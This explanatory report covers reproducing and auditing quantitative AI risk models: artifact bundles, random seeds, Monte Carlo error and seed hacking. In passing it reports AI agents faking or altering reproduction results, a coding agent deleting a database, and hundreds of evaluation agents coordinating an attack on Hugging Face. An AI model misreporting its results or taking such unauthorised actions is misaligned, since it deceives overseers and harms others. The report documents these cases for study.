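# Reproducibility and auditability of quantitative AI risk models

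## What an AI risk model computes and what it means to reproduce it

A quantitative AI risk model is a set of equations or a computer simulation that uses stated inputs to estimate the likelihood or size of some harm from artificial intelligence. The result might be an expected yearly loss in dollars, a probability of catastrophe, or a date by which AI systems will have a dangerous ability. Such a model is reproducible if someone else can use the original data and code to get the published number. It is auditable if an outsider can examine whether the evidence supports the published claims. People in the field also call AI systems "models", so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk model" for the calculation.

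### What goes in and what comes out

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides risk modelling into two steps. Modellers first build a scenario of the causal steps from a hazard (such as an AI system that can write working malware) to a harm (such as a hospital losing its records). They then estimate how likely the scenario is and how severe the harm would be. They usually combine tests of AI systems, records of past incidents and expert judgement, because each source has large gaps. The output is a number with a unit, such as dollars of expected damage a year, or a statement of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage".

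The main kinds of model differ in how they get from hazard to harm:

- An attack-chain model breaks an attack into steps, then multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that every step succeeds and by the damage that a success does.
- A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards, through "and" and "or" branches, to the combinations of smaller failures that could bring it about.
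- A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each state of a variable given the variables that point to it, so that new evidence about one of them changes the estimates for the rest.
- A capability forecast projects when AI systems will be able to do some particular thing.

These overlap in practice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which comes mostly from the research group SaferAI, builds nine attack-chain models and represents them as Bayesian networks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to show when an AI system has come close to an intolerable level of risk. Fault trees are much older and came into large-scale use with a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

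Capability forecasts differ from the other cases because an ability is not yet a harm. Touzet and colleagues insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. But a forecast date often makes headlines on its own, and it comes from the same sort of simulation code, so it raises the same questions about how to check it.

### A small invented model

An invented attack-chain model that can be worked by hand has all the relevant parts. In this model, criminals launch 1,000 AI-assisted attacks a year on some class of company. Each attack has two steps, such as getting into the network and then getting the data out, and does damage only if both succeed. Nobody knows the exact values of the two success probabilities or the average damage, so the model uses a distribution for each instead of a single number.

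The probability of the first step follows a Beta(2,8) distribution. A beta distribution spreads belief over the numbers between 0 and 1, and its two parameters act roughly like counts of successes and failures. The mean is 2/(2+8), or 0.2. Larger counts in the same proportion, such as Beta(20,80), would keep that mean and narrow the spread. Here the counts total only ten, so the spread is wide, with 90% of the belief between about 0.04 and 0.43. The probability of the second step follows Beta(3,7), which has a mean of 0.3 and a 90% range of about 0.10 to 0.55.

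The mean loss per successful attack follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. The distribution represents the modellers' uncertainty about this average. Its median is $100,000, and the standard deviation of the loss's natural logarithm is 1.5. Moving up one standard deviation multiplies the loss by e^1.5, about 4.5, and moving down one divides it by the same factor, so the modellers assign a probability of roughly two-thirds to the range from $22,000 to $450,000. The long upper tail pulls the distribution's mean well above its median. For a lognormal distribution with log standard deviation σ, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), which here gives $100,000 × e^1.125, or about $308,000.

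If the three uncertain quantities are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values:

1,000 attacks × 0.2 × 0.3 × $308,000 ≈ $18.5 million a year

So the model has 60 successful attacks in an average year, at $308,000 each. The $18.5 million is an average over everything the modellers consider possible, and most of the probability lies below it. Half lies below about $4.4 million, and only about a fifth lies above $18.5 million. To see the whole spread, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value from each distribution, multiplies them, stores the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The average of the stored results will differ slightly from the exact figure, by an amount that depends on the random numbers drawn.

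The result also depends on choices that a reader cannot see in it, such as the assumption that the steps of an attack are independent. According to Jackson and colleagues in their survey of open problems, most current models assume independence, but the assumption can be justified in few of them, since an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the two step probabilities in the invented model have a correlation of 0.5, the expected loss rises from $18.5 million to about $21 million. The simulation also draws a single mean loss for the whole year. Drawing a new loss for every successful attack would give the same expected loss but a much narrower spread, because sixty or so separate draws largely average out. A check of the expected loss alone would not detect this difference.

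### From inputs to headline

A published figure is produced in several steps. The first is choosing the inputs, here seven numbers (the 1,000 attacks and two parameters for each of the three distributions), for whatever reasons the modellers had. The code reads the inputs, draws the random values, multiplies, and stores the outputs, for instance a file of 100,000 simulated yearly losses and a short table with their mean, median and percentiles. The authors then write a manuscript, copying figures from that table and describing in words what the code did. The last step is the headline, the one sentence in an abstract or a ministerial briefing that most people will read.

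An error can enter at any step in the chain. If the programmer passes the $100,000 to a function that expects a mean instead of a median, the expected loss falls from $18.5 million to $6 million. The authors might change an input late on, rerun the model, and update the results table but forget the abstract. A press officer might drop the word "expected", so that readers take $18.5 million for the likely loss, although the model assigns a four-in-five probability to a smaller one.

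Different checks test different links, and it helps to have a separate word for each.

| Act | Starting point | On the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | The authors' stored outputs | Average the 100,000 stored losses and compare the result with the printed mean |
| Regenerate | The authors' inputs and code | Run the simulation again to produce the file of losses itself |
| Reproduce | The authors' data and code | Arrive at the published $18.5 million, by recomputing or regenerating |
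| Replicate | New data or independently written code | Ask other experts for the probabilities, or program the model afresh, and see whether the result is consistent |
| Audit | The claims and all the evidence behind them | Have someone other than the authors judge whether the evidence supports the headline |

Recomputing takes little effort and catches copying errors, but it cannot catch the confusion of mean and median, because the stored losses already contain the mistake. Regenerating lets the checker see the code at work, but it requires that everything the code once read still exists. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, cannot be fully regenerated because the images used to fit its model for combining detector scores are gone. The paper's released table of detector scores for each image lets anyone recompute the experiments without running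 a detector. The fitted model was also released, so others can run it again, but nobody can refit it from scratch or inspect the images used to fit it. A risk model would be in the same position if Beta(2,8) summarised a set of expert answers that the modellers had since lost. A checker could rerun the simulation with those parameters but could not find out whether they were right.

Different fields have used "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" when the data, code and conditions of analysis are the same, and "replicability" when a new study collects its own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used the terms the opposite way when it began awarding badges to papers in 2016. A "replicated" result was one that a different team had obtained with the original authors'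 materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the society would swap the two terms to match their use in other sciences. Papers that already had badges kept them, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means the same as "Results Reproduced" on one from 2021.

Even after the swap, an intermediate case remains that matters a lot for simulations, in which a second team writes new code from the published description but keeps the original inputs. This is less than a new study with new data, but unlike rerunning the old code, it tests whether the description is complete and accurate. It seems fair to call this replication, provided the team states what it kept.

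### Why the working matters so much for AI risk

An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that catastrophic AI events have not happened, and that few people have documented the near misses that might stand in for them. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without testing it against outcomes, but waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose.

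In finance, losses can expose errors in a risk model. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. According to Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013), the bank's report on the loss partly blamed a spreadsheet for Value at Risk, a standard measure of how much a portfolio might lose. A faulty formula had made the figure too low. An AI risk model with a comparable mistake could stay in use for years without a loss that prompted anyone to check the formula.

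Some evidence about outcomes does exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) notes that the absence of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on that risk. It adds that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not change, the modelers have reason to review it. This check could expose a tenfold error, but estimates of the damage from cyber attacks vary so widely between sources that it could hardly distinguish $18.5 million from $21 million.

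Often a reader can only inspect the model's working. In the invented model, raising the log standard deviation of the loss from 1.5 to 2, with the median still at $100,000, raises the expected yearly loss from $18.5 million to about $44 million. Records of past attacks may not be good enough to settle which value is better, but a reader who can see the 1.5 can at least dispute it. Murray and colleagues publish their cyber estimates in detail for much the same reason, so that experts can find exactly where they disagree. They also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right. But the pressure to use such numbers will grow as rules like the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call on developers to model their risks.

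### Reproducible and still wrong

Reproducing a number does not show that it is correct. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* called success with the authors' own materials only "a weak form of reproducibility". The National Academies compare the problem to archery, where three arrows can land close together but far from the centre, and an archer who does not know where the centre is cannot judge accuracy from how tightly they cluster. Everyone who ran the code that confused the mean with the median would get the same wrong figure of $6 million, on any machine.

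The best-known real example comes from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average between 1946 and 2009. Politicians on both sides of the Atlantic cited their work in favour of austerity. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, first tried to get the result from the data on the two economists' website and could not, because the site did not show which series, years and methods the paper had used. Then Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. With it Herndon and colleagues came very close to the published figures, and that was how they found the problems: a coding error, missing country-years and an odd way of weighting the averages. Their corrected figure was growth of 2.2%. (They called the exercise a replication.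 By the National Academies' definition it was a reproduction.)

The coding error was a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff conceded this error but disputed the other two criticisms, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. The row error alone accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the published figure and the corrected one. Most of the gap depends on which years belong in the sample and how much weight each country should get, and rerunning the spreadsheet cannot settle either question.

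## What an artifact bundle contains

Herndon and colleagues could check Reinhart and Rogoff's figure only after the two economists had sent them a spreadsheet. An artifact bundle makes such a request unnecessary. It is a versioned package of the code, inputs, settings, stored outputs and instructions behind a published result, and anyone can download it. For the invented attack-chain model, with its expected loss of $18.5 million a year, the package might look like this:

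```
README.md            which command produces which published number
model.py             draws the values, multiplies them, stores the losses
parameters.json      1,000 attacks; Beta(2,8); Beta(3,7); $100,000; 1.5
inputs/              records and expert answers behind those seven numbers
environment.lock     exact versions of Python and every library
seeds.txt            starting values for the random number generator
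outputs/losses.csv   the 100,000 simulated yearly losses
results/table1.py    turns the losses into the published table
MANIFEST.sha256      a fingerprint of every file above
```

The model itself might take up thirty lines. Most of the other files are there for outside readers, who do not know what files and software the modellers had on their computers, or what they were assuming, when they ran it.

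### Code at a named commit

Most researchers keep code in Git, a system that records a project's history as a series of saved states called commits. Git names each commit with a string of letters and digits computed from its files and the history before it, so the name identifies only that state. A link to a repository on a site like GitHub opens whatever state is current. Suppose the modellers publish an estimate of $18.5 million in March and change the log standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 in June. A reader who follows the paper's link in July and runs the model will get about $44 million. The March version is still in the history, but the link does not identify which commit it was. A tag, which is a readable label such as "v1.0", helps, but the owner can later move it to a different commit, so it is safer to print the commit's name as well.

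Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, met this problem while testing how well AI coding agents reproduce machine-learning papers. For a paper called HELIX, one agent rebuilt the architecture described in the paper but kept the batch size and learning rate from the released files. Another agent then searched the repository for a revision that matched the paper's architecture and took the settings from there, after which a later attempt got numbers compatible with the published ones. The search would have been unnecessary if the HELIX paper had named a commit.

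### Inputs and parameters

A web page is a worse reference than a repository because it usually has no public history. If a modeller takes a loss figure from an incident report and the publisher later revises the report, a reader cannot tell whether the modeller misread the original. The bundle therefore needs a copy of each input, or at least the relevant extract, with its source and retrieval date.

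Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, treats stable and unstable inputs differently. The study tests whether an auditor can use the records AI agents leave to answer questions such as who authorised an action. Solozobov applied the method to 140 synthetic scenarios and to public accounts of three incidents, including a Replit coding agent's deletion of a database in July 2025. A program generates the scenarios from listed seeds, so anyone can regenerate them bit for bit. The incident reports may change, so the archived release lists their addresses with a retrieval date and includes copies of their content. Developers of risk models that mix simulated data with incident records could do the same. This would not make the results more valid, however. Solozobov wrote both the program that generates the scenarios and the rules that classify them, and therefore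 calls the exercise only a test of feasibility.

Sometimes the data are available but the preparation step is missing. The code for *Effective Model Pruning* loaded 10,000 validation images and put them all in one class without raising an error. The validation loss, a measure of prediction error, was 8.898, compared with 2.303 in the paper. After a script sorted the images by their true labels, the loss was 2.288.

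A parameter file holds the settings of the published run in one place, outside the code. Without it, the settings are scattered across scripts and typed commands, and a reader who finds two values for the same setting can't tell which one the run used. Wang and colleagues found that another paper gave a learning rate of 0.0001 in its text and 0.001 in its code. A parameter file saved from the run would have shown which one produced the results.

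### Software environment and seeds

The same code can give different results, or fail to run, under different versions of the libraries it uses. An environment file lists the exact versions, and a container packages the libraries together with the operating system. In one ReproBridge test, an agent failed to install compatible image-processing libraries for its graphics processors and could not run any of six experiments. Another session had worked out the right versions and how to build them from source. When a later agent received that installation procedure, it ran all six experiments without changing the code. A small risk model uses fewer libraries, but it also depends on a random number generator, which can change between versions.

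The seed list records the values used to start the random number generator. Without it, a rerun draws different random values, and a reader who gets $18.3 million has to judge whether chance or a mistake explains the difference from the reported figure.

### Stored outputs and the scripts that read them

Raw outputs are the results of individual runs, before anyone averages them. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) kept an unusually full set from their comparison of three programs that scan AI model files for malicious code. Each program scanned the same 170 test files, for a total of 510 scans. The frozen bundle contains a record of each scan and the scanner's raw output, along with the scanner versions, a list of the test files and a ledger of reviewed judgements about what each output meant. Scripts computed the published figures from these files, so none were typed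 in by hand.

Raw outputs let readers recalculate results under their own assumptions. One of the scanners, ModelScan, has perfect precision and recall in the paper, but only on the groups of related files for which it reached a verdict. It detected 22 of the 70 malicious groups and failed to finish analysing the other 48. Counting unfinished scans as misses would lower its recall to 31%. Lan and colleagues point out the unfinished scans, but if they had published only the perfect score, no reader could have calculated this figure. The bundle's one gap is that the researchers kept no details of the processor, memory or storage, so they warn that their timings (from 65 milliseconds for the fastest scanner to 14 seconds for the slowest) do not carry over to other machines.

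A bundle needs a script for each table and figure as well as the raw outputs, because a written description often does not specify the last step. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* scores formulas by how many edits separate them from the correct ones. It does not specify how to combine the scores of several formulas, and the released code had no script for the table. An agent added up four scores and reported 60, when it should have averaged them to get 15.

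### Fingerprints, guide and archive

A manifest lists every file in the bundle with its SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters computed from the file's contents. Changing one digit in `losses.csv` produces a completely different hash, so a reader can confirm in a few seconds that a download is complete and that no file has changed since the authors made the list. In the ReproBridge tests, an agent edited its result files after the program had ended, replacing a measured 32.5 seconds with a projection of 206. A hash taken when the program stopped would not have matched the edited files.

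A hash cannot show that a file was correct in the first place. Whoever replaces a file can also replace its line in the manifest, so the authors should print the manifest's hash somewhere they cannot edit without anyone noticing, such as the paper.

The guide, usually a file called README, maps each published result to the command that produces it. Without one, a reader may have all the code and still not know where to begin. The paper ETTFS was released without its measurement code, and an agent searched 6,377 lines of Python for it. Writing a guide with one line per table would have exposed the omission before publication, because the authors would have had no command to list.

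The README for Graber's *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (2026) provides such a map, matching every table and figure to its command. Graber offers the numerical claims "to be reproduced rather than trusted". Graber studies an incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents inside an OpenAI evaluation found a shared message board and 684 of them attacked the company Hugging Face, using a mean field game. This is a mathematical model of many interchangeable decision-makers who respond to the crowd as a whole. The main input is a file of data about each agent, which Graber took from the website of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The paper gives the file's address and retrieval date, 21 September 2026, and the release includes the data Graber derived from it.

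Graber develops the code on GitHub but has also deposited it in Zenodo, a public research archive, which gave it a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the deposit even if its web address changes. An author can delete a GitHub repository or lose it along with an account, while an archive commits to keeping what it has accepted. Zenodo issues a DOI for each version and another for the project as a whole, which leads to the newest version. A paper that cites the project DOI, like one that links to a repository, may therefore send readers to a later version than the one it used. The scanner benchmark's paper gives only a GitHub address, so its hashes would let a reader detect a change to the files only if the reader still had the original hashes and the repository still existed.

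### How often released code runs

In 2022 Ana Trisovic and three co-authors reported rerunning more than 9,000 files of code in the statistical language R, which researchers had deposited in Harvard's Dataverse archive. Of these files, 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after automatic cleaning of the code.

The ReproBridge data are much more recent and come from machine learning. Wang and colleagues started with 742 spotlight papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of these, 241 had released code and were not purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of the 241 at random and dropped 14 because of missing materials, heavy computing needs or reliance on closed models. The remaining 36 papers had 1,463 results in their main tables that the team could try to reproduce. Five people worked on them independently, each with AI assistance and on a separate server.

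| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with the published number | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Ran, but gave an incompatible number | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing files, dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Blocked by computing limits or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The team counted a result as "compatible" if the published number fell within an interval around the mean of the five attempts. The interval extended about three standard deviations to each side, and never less than 1% of the mean. This test is lenient for noisy experiments, whose intervals can be very wide. Even so, about 15% of the results that people managed to compute did not match the paper, so checking only whether the code finishes would have missed 183 failures.

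The 70% excludes papers without code, so it is not a rate for the whole conference, as Wang and colleagues point out. It also comes from people who had AI assistants and a protocol to follow, so a reader working alone for an afternoon would probably do worse.

### What a better bundle changes

The main ReproBridge experiment measured how much the packaging matters. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, worked through each paper and its code and produced a "refined artifact" consisting of repaired code, an installation procedure, launchers (scripts that start each experiment and collect its result) and a guide explaining the choices made. New agents then attempted the 1,029 results that the human team had already reproduced. Some received the original release and others the refined version, and none saw the conversations in which Opus 5 had built it. An attempt counted as a success if its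 number fell inside the interval and a separate AI auditor found no sign that the agent had copied or altered the number.

| Model | Success with released code | Success with refined artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |

The average rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, and the agents' usage costs fell by about a fifth. The weaker models gained most. With the original code, success depended heavily on how well an agent could guess what the authors had left out, and the refined artifacts removed most of this difference between agents. In the first round, Gemini matched 869 published numbers from the original code, but the auditor rejected 173 of those matches. With the refined artifacts, the auditor rejected 6 out of 938. Agents apparently fake results less often when they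 have a clear way to run the experiment.

To test how much each part of the bundle helps, the team gave Sonnet 5 incomplete bundles for 287 of the results, from 12 papers. It succeeded on 73.9% with the original code and on 93.0% with the complete bundle. Removing the repaired code, along with every description of the repairs, lowered success by 5.2 percentage points. Removing the installation procedure lowered it by 4.5 points, the guide by 3.8 and the launchers by 3.1. Each part seems to help, but their order of importance is much less certain, because the team ran this test only once and Sonnet 5's score on the full benchmark varied by a point or more between repeated rounds. Agents that received the working folder left over from an earlier attempt, with its code, scripts and logs but no results or standard guide, succeeded on 81.2%, so modellers with little time can still help by publishing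 an untidy folder.

Refined artifacts can also pass mistakes on to their users. Across the four models in the first round, 813 failures became successes and 136 successes became failures, some of the latter because the repairs had introduced a wrong choice. The auditor also missed 8 of the 39 invalid results that two people found when they reviewed a sample. All the users were AI agents, so the experiment did not measure how much time a human reader would save.

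Building the artifacts cost about $140 per paper. A typical risk model should be far cheaper to package than a machine-learning experiment, because it needs no graphics processors and may run in minutes on a laptop.

### What AI risk models have released

Published risk models vary widely in what they give readers. Gomez's *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control* presents a project from a 2024 course by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. The simulation weighs an AI system's dangerous capabilities against the protective measures around it. Gomez links to a GitHub repository and a notebook that readers can run online. This is more than many authors provide, but neither link points to a specific commit.

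*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, published in 2023 by the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six propositions. The project's members argue that ordinary program code is not transparent, because an expert on the subject may be unable to read it. They built their model in Analytica, a visual tool that lets a reader click on any quantity to see its formula and change the inputs in a browser. An expert in AI policy would probably learn more from their diagram than from a Python script. But the online model can change and the article names no version, so a reader who gets a different answer next year will not know whether the model is still the same. The article also gives no random seed, though the project's members attribute the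 small squiggles in their graphs to the finite number of random draws.

In *Dynamical models of AI governability*, the research group EleutherAI models whether the AI systems that build later AI systems will stay cooperative with human oversight. The article has an interactive explorer with a slider for every parameter and presets for the calibrations it discusses. The presets let a reader who has moved the sliders return to the published settings, so they partly replace a parameter file.

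A preprint from June 2026 takes nearly the opposite approach, printing its inputs but providing no code. It models loss of control over AI as a bowtie, a diagram in which threats lead through barriers to one central event and from there through more barriers to its consequences. An appendix lists a low, a likely and a high value for the probability of each of six threats and for the chance that each barrier fails. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the failure chances of its barriers, then adds up the six products, which anyone can do by hand. The averages of the printed ranges give 12.9%, and the preprint reports 12.8%. With all six threats at their lowest values, the sum is 8.2%, which also agrees with the preprint.

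If the draws are independent, as the preprint specifies, the middle 90% of results should cover roughly 3.7 percentage points, but the published range, from 11.3% to 14.4%, covers only 3.1. With 1,000 draws, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The authors ran the model in Excel and confirmed it in Python, but they link to neither the spreadsheet nor the code, so readers who find this discrepancy cannot trace its cause.

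The table sets these four models beside Graber's. A dash means unconfirmed.

| Model | Code | Inputs | Seed | Raw outputs | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez, loss of control | Repository and online notebook | Ranges in the project write-up | — | — | No commit named |
| *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* | Formulas open to inspection in a live model | Visible and adjustable | None named | Calculated live | None named |
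| EleutherAI, governability | Runs in a public explorer | Sliders, with presets | — | — | — |
| Bowtie model of loss of control, 2026 | No link | Printed in full | None named | Summary figures and charts only | None for the code |
| Graber, July 2026 incident | Repository and archive | Derived data, with source and date | — | — | Zenodo deposit with a DOI |

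## Random seeds and the error they hide

Neither the bowtie model nor *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* specifies a random seed, so anyone who reruns them will get slightly different numbers from the published ones. A seed could make the numbers match exactly, but a match would only show that both runs drew the same random values. It would not show how much the result could change with other values, and that change can be quite large for a risk model with a long upper tail.

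### From a seed to a result

Most simulations use a pseudorandom number generator, an arithmetic rule that turns one number, called the state, into a random-looking output and a new state. The seed sets the first state and so determines the whole sequence of outputs.

A generator small enough to work by hand multiplies its state by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 7 gives 38, which leaves 6. Then 6 gives 33, which leaves 1, and the next two states are 8 and 11. Dividing the four states by 16 gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875.

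The invented attack-chain model needs three such numbers for each simulated year. For 0.375, the program looks up the value in the Beta(2,8) distribution that has 37.5% of the belief below it. That value, about 0.14, is the first step's probability of success. In the same way, 0.0625 becomes a probability of 0.11 for the second step, and 0.5 becomes the median loss of $100,000. The first simulated year therefore has a loss of 1,000 × 0.14 × 0.11 × $100,000, or about $1.5 million. Anyone who starts from seed 7 gets the same simulated years in the same order, and so the same average.

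A seed reproduces a run only if nothing else changes the random number generator's state. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) advises setting the seed once, at the start, and storing the generator's state at the start of every repetition. A program that reset the same seed before each of 10,000 simulated years would produce the same year every time. The stored states let a modeller rerun a single odd repetition or continue a run that was too short.

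*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) shows that restoring a run without the state of its random number generator can change how the run continues. The experiments rewind an AI agent to an earlier point in its run and let it continue. Two fresh runs with the same seed agreed in all 24 cases. When the experimenters restored an exact snapshot from the middle of a run but restarted the generator from the seed, the continuation differed from the original in 9 to 24 of the 24 cases, depending on the set-up. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The differences disappeared once the snapshot included the generator's state.

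### The error in a repeatable result

The standard measure of Monte Carlo error is the Monte Carlo standard error, which *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) defines as the standard deviation of an estimate across hypothetical repetitions of the whole simulation. For a mean, it equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual results and n is the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

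In the invented model, the standard deviation s follows from the inputs. For the three uncertain quantities, the ratio of the mean square to the square of the mean is 1.364 and 1.212 for the two probabilities and 9.488 for the loss. Because the quantities are independent, the ratio for the yearly loss is the product of the three, about 15.7. Subtracting 1 and taking the square root gives 3.8, so s is 3.8 times the mean yearly loss, or about $71 million. Most of it comes from the long tail of the loss distribution.

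With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 3.8% of the mean, or $0.7 million. Two runs with different seeds could easily give $17.8 million and $19.2 million, and each result would be repeatable with its own seed. Reducing the error to 1% takes (3.83/0.01)² draws, or about 147,000. With the 100,000 losses in the sample bundle, the error is 1.2%, about $0.2 million, so a reader who reruns the model with another seed and gets $18.3 million has no reason to suspect a mistake.

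Most modellers have to estimate s from the same draws. When the tail is long, a typical run contains too few of the largest losses, so the estimates of s and the standard error usually come out somewhat low. In 1997 the EPA, America's environmental regulator, told its risk assessors to use more simulations than they think necessary, always to record their seeds, and ideally to repeat the simulation with several non-overlapping stretches of random numbers.

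This error is easily confused with the uncertainty that the model is meant to express. In the invented model, 90% of the simulated losses fall between about $0.2 million and $70 million. That range reflects what the modellers do not know about attackers and losses, and a billion draws would not narrow it. The error bars on Murray and colleagues' cyber results also show this uncertainty. They cover the middle half of the simulated risk, so a reader cannot tell from them how much another seed would change the average.

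Percentiles have a standard error of their own, which Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, gives as

√(α(1−α)) / (h(q) × √n)

where α is the level (0.99 for the 99th percentile), q is the percentile itself and h(q) is the probability density of the results at that point. Far out in the tail the density is tiny, which makes the error large. With 10,000 draws the invented model's median has an error of about 2%. Its 99th percentile, roughly $225 million, has an error of about 6%, or $14 million.

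Modellers rarely know the density, so Shevchenko recommends a method that doesn't require it. The modeller sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The number of losses below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution, so a 95% interval runs between the losses ranked nα ± 1.96√(nα(1−α)). For the 99th percentile of 10,000 draws, these are the 9,880th and 9,920th losses, which would typically be about $200 million and $260 million in the invented model. For the 99.9th percentile, Shevchenko suggests at least 100,000 draws.

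### Catastrophes that never come up

Suppose the invented model also includes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year and a cost of $100 billion. This raises the expected yearly loss by $10 million, or more than half. But the chance that a run of 10,000 draws contains no catastrophe is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Another 37% of runs contain one, 18% contain two, and the remaining 8% contain three or more. So the catastrophe adds nothing, $10 million, $20 million or more to the average, depending on the seed.

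The standard error of a simulated probability is √(p(1−p)/n). For a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 draws, it is about 1 in 10,000, as large as the probability itself. Reducing it to 10% of the probability would take about a million draws. The formula is misleading when the event never occurs in the run, because the observed frequency of zero gives a standard error of zero. An upper bound is better in that case. If the true probability were 3 in 10,000, the event would still be absent from 5% of runs of 10,000 draws, so its absence from one run cannot rule out probabilities much below that.

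The modeller could avoid the problem by taking the catastrophe out of the simulation and adding 1/10,000 × $100 billion directly. If the catastrophe is too entangled with the rest of the model to remove, the program can simulate it in half of the runs and give each of those runs a weight of 1/5,000, which restores the right average with far less noise.

However, more draws cannot help if the inputs leave out the tail. Murray and colleagues warn that their experts' estimates describe uncertainty about averages, not the full range of individual outcomes. The method probably underestimates the total risk when losses have a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

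### Choosing a flattering seed

If a modeller runs the original model, without the catastrophe, on twenty seeds with 10,000 draws each, the results will range from roughly $17 million to $20 million. The modeller can then publish whichever result suits the argument, and a rerun with the same code and seed will reproduce it exactly. With the catastrophe included, trying ten seeds gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that produces no catastrophe. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls choosing a seed for its result "seed hacking".

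Machine learning has the best measurements of how much picking a favorable seed can inflate a result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared sound and flawed ways of testing classifiers on about 2,000 datasets, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.045 on average, and raised it in 92% of datasets. The inflation shrank as the datasets grew and disappeared by about 5,000 rows. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how noisy the result was to begin with. For a risk model, that depends on how many draws it used and how long its tail is.

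A single seed can mislead even when nobody chose it for its result. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first used one seed for a control experiment that disables randomly chosen parts of a language model. For Pythia 1B, the result was 36.05%. Eight more seeds averaged 8%, and the original value was the highest of the nine. For OLMo 1B, the original seed's result was right in the middle. With only one run per model, nobody could have known that the first result was unusual and the second was typical.

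The obvious remedy is to run many seeds and report the spread. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which tests ways to control errors by AI agents, uses fixed seeds for its examples and repeats its two main tests with 20 seeds. In one test, checking only an agent's final answer gave an average risk of 0.110 after conditions changed, with a standard error of 0.004. Two methods that check the whole chain of steps gave 0.024 and 0.019, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The standard error of 0.004 applies to the average of 20 seeds, and single seeds would vary by about √20 times as much, or 0.018.

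A risk modeller can do the same with 20 seeds of 10,000 draws each. The spread of the 20 results shows the error of a single run without a formula, and this method also works for percentiles. The headline figure should come from all 200,000 draws together, which gives it an error of about 0.9%.

Setting the number of runs in advance also helps. The clinical prediction study chose its numbers from a pilot, did not change them after any main result was known, and never redrew a simulated dataset, even one that contained no events. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) reports its 1,000 repetitions, its master seed of 20260609 and its standard error together. The error is about 0.7 percentage points for a coverage rate of 95%, so the paper warns readers not to make much of differences of about one point. Many reports on risk models could include a similar statement.

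### Separate streams

Suppose the modellers decide that the number of attacks is uncertain too, so the program now draws it at the start of each year. Every later draw in the run then gets a different random number than before. With the toy generator and the seed 7, 0.375 used to set the first step's probability. It now sets the number of attacks, and the first step gets 0.0625. If the average moves from $18.3 million to $19.1 million, the modellers cannot tell how much of the change comes from the new assumption and how much from the different random numbers.

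Giving each input its own stream of random numbers prevents this. The program derives four seeds from one master seed, and adding a stream for the number of attacks does not change the other three. However, some methods of drawing from a beta distribution reject unsuitable candidates and try again, so the number of random values they use depends on the parameters. The worked example uses exactly one random number per draw, because it looks up the value at that number's position in the distribution.

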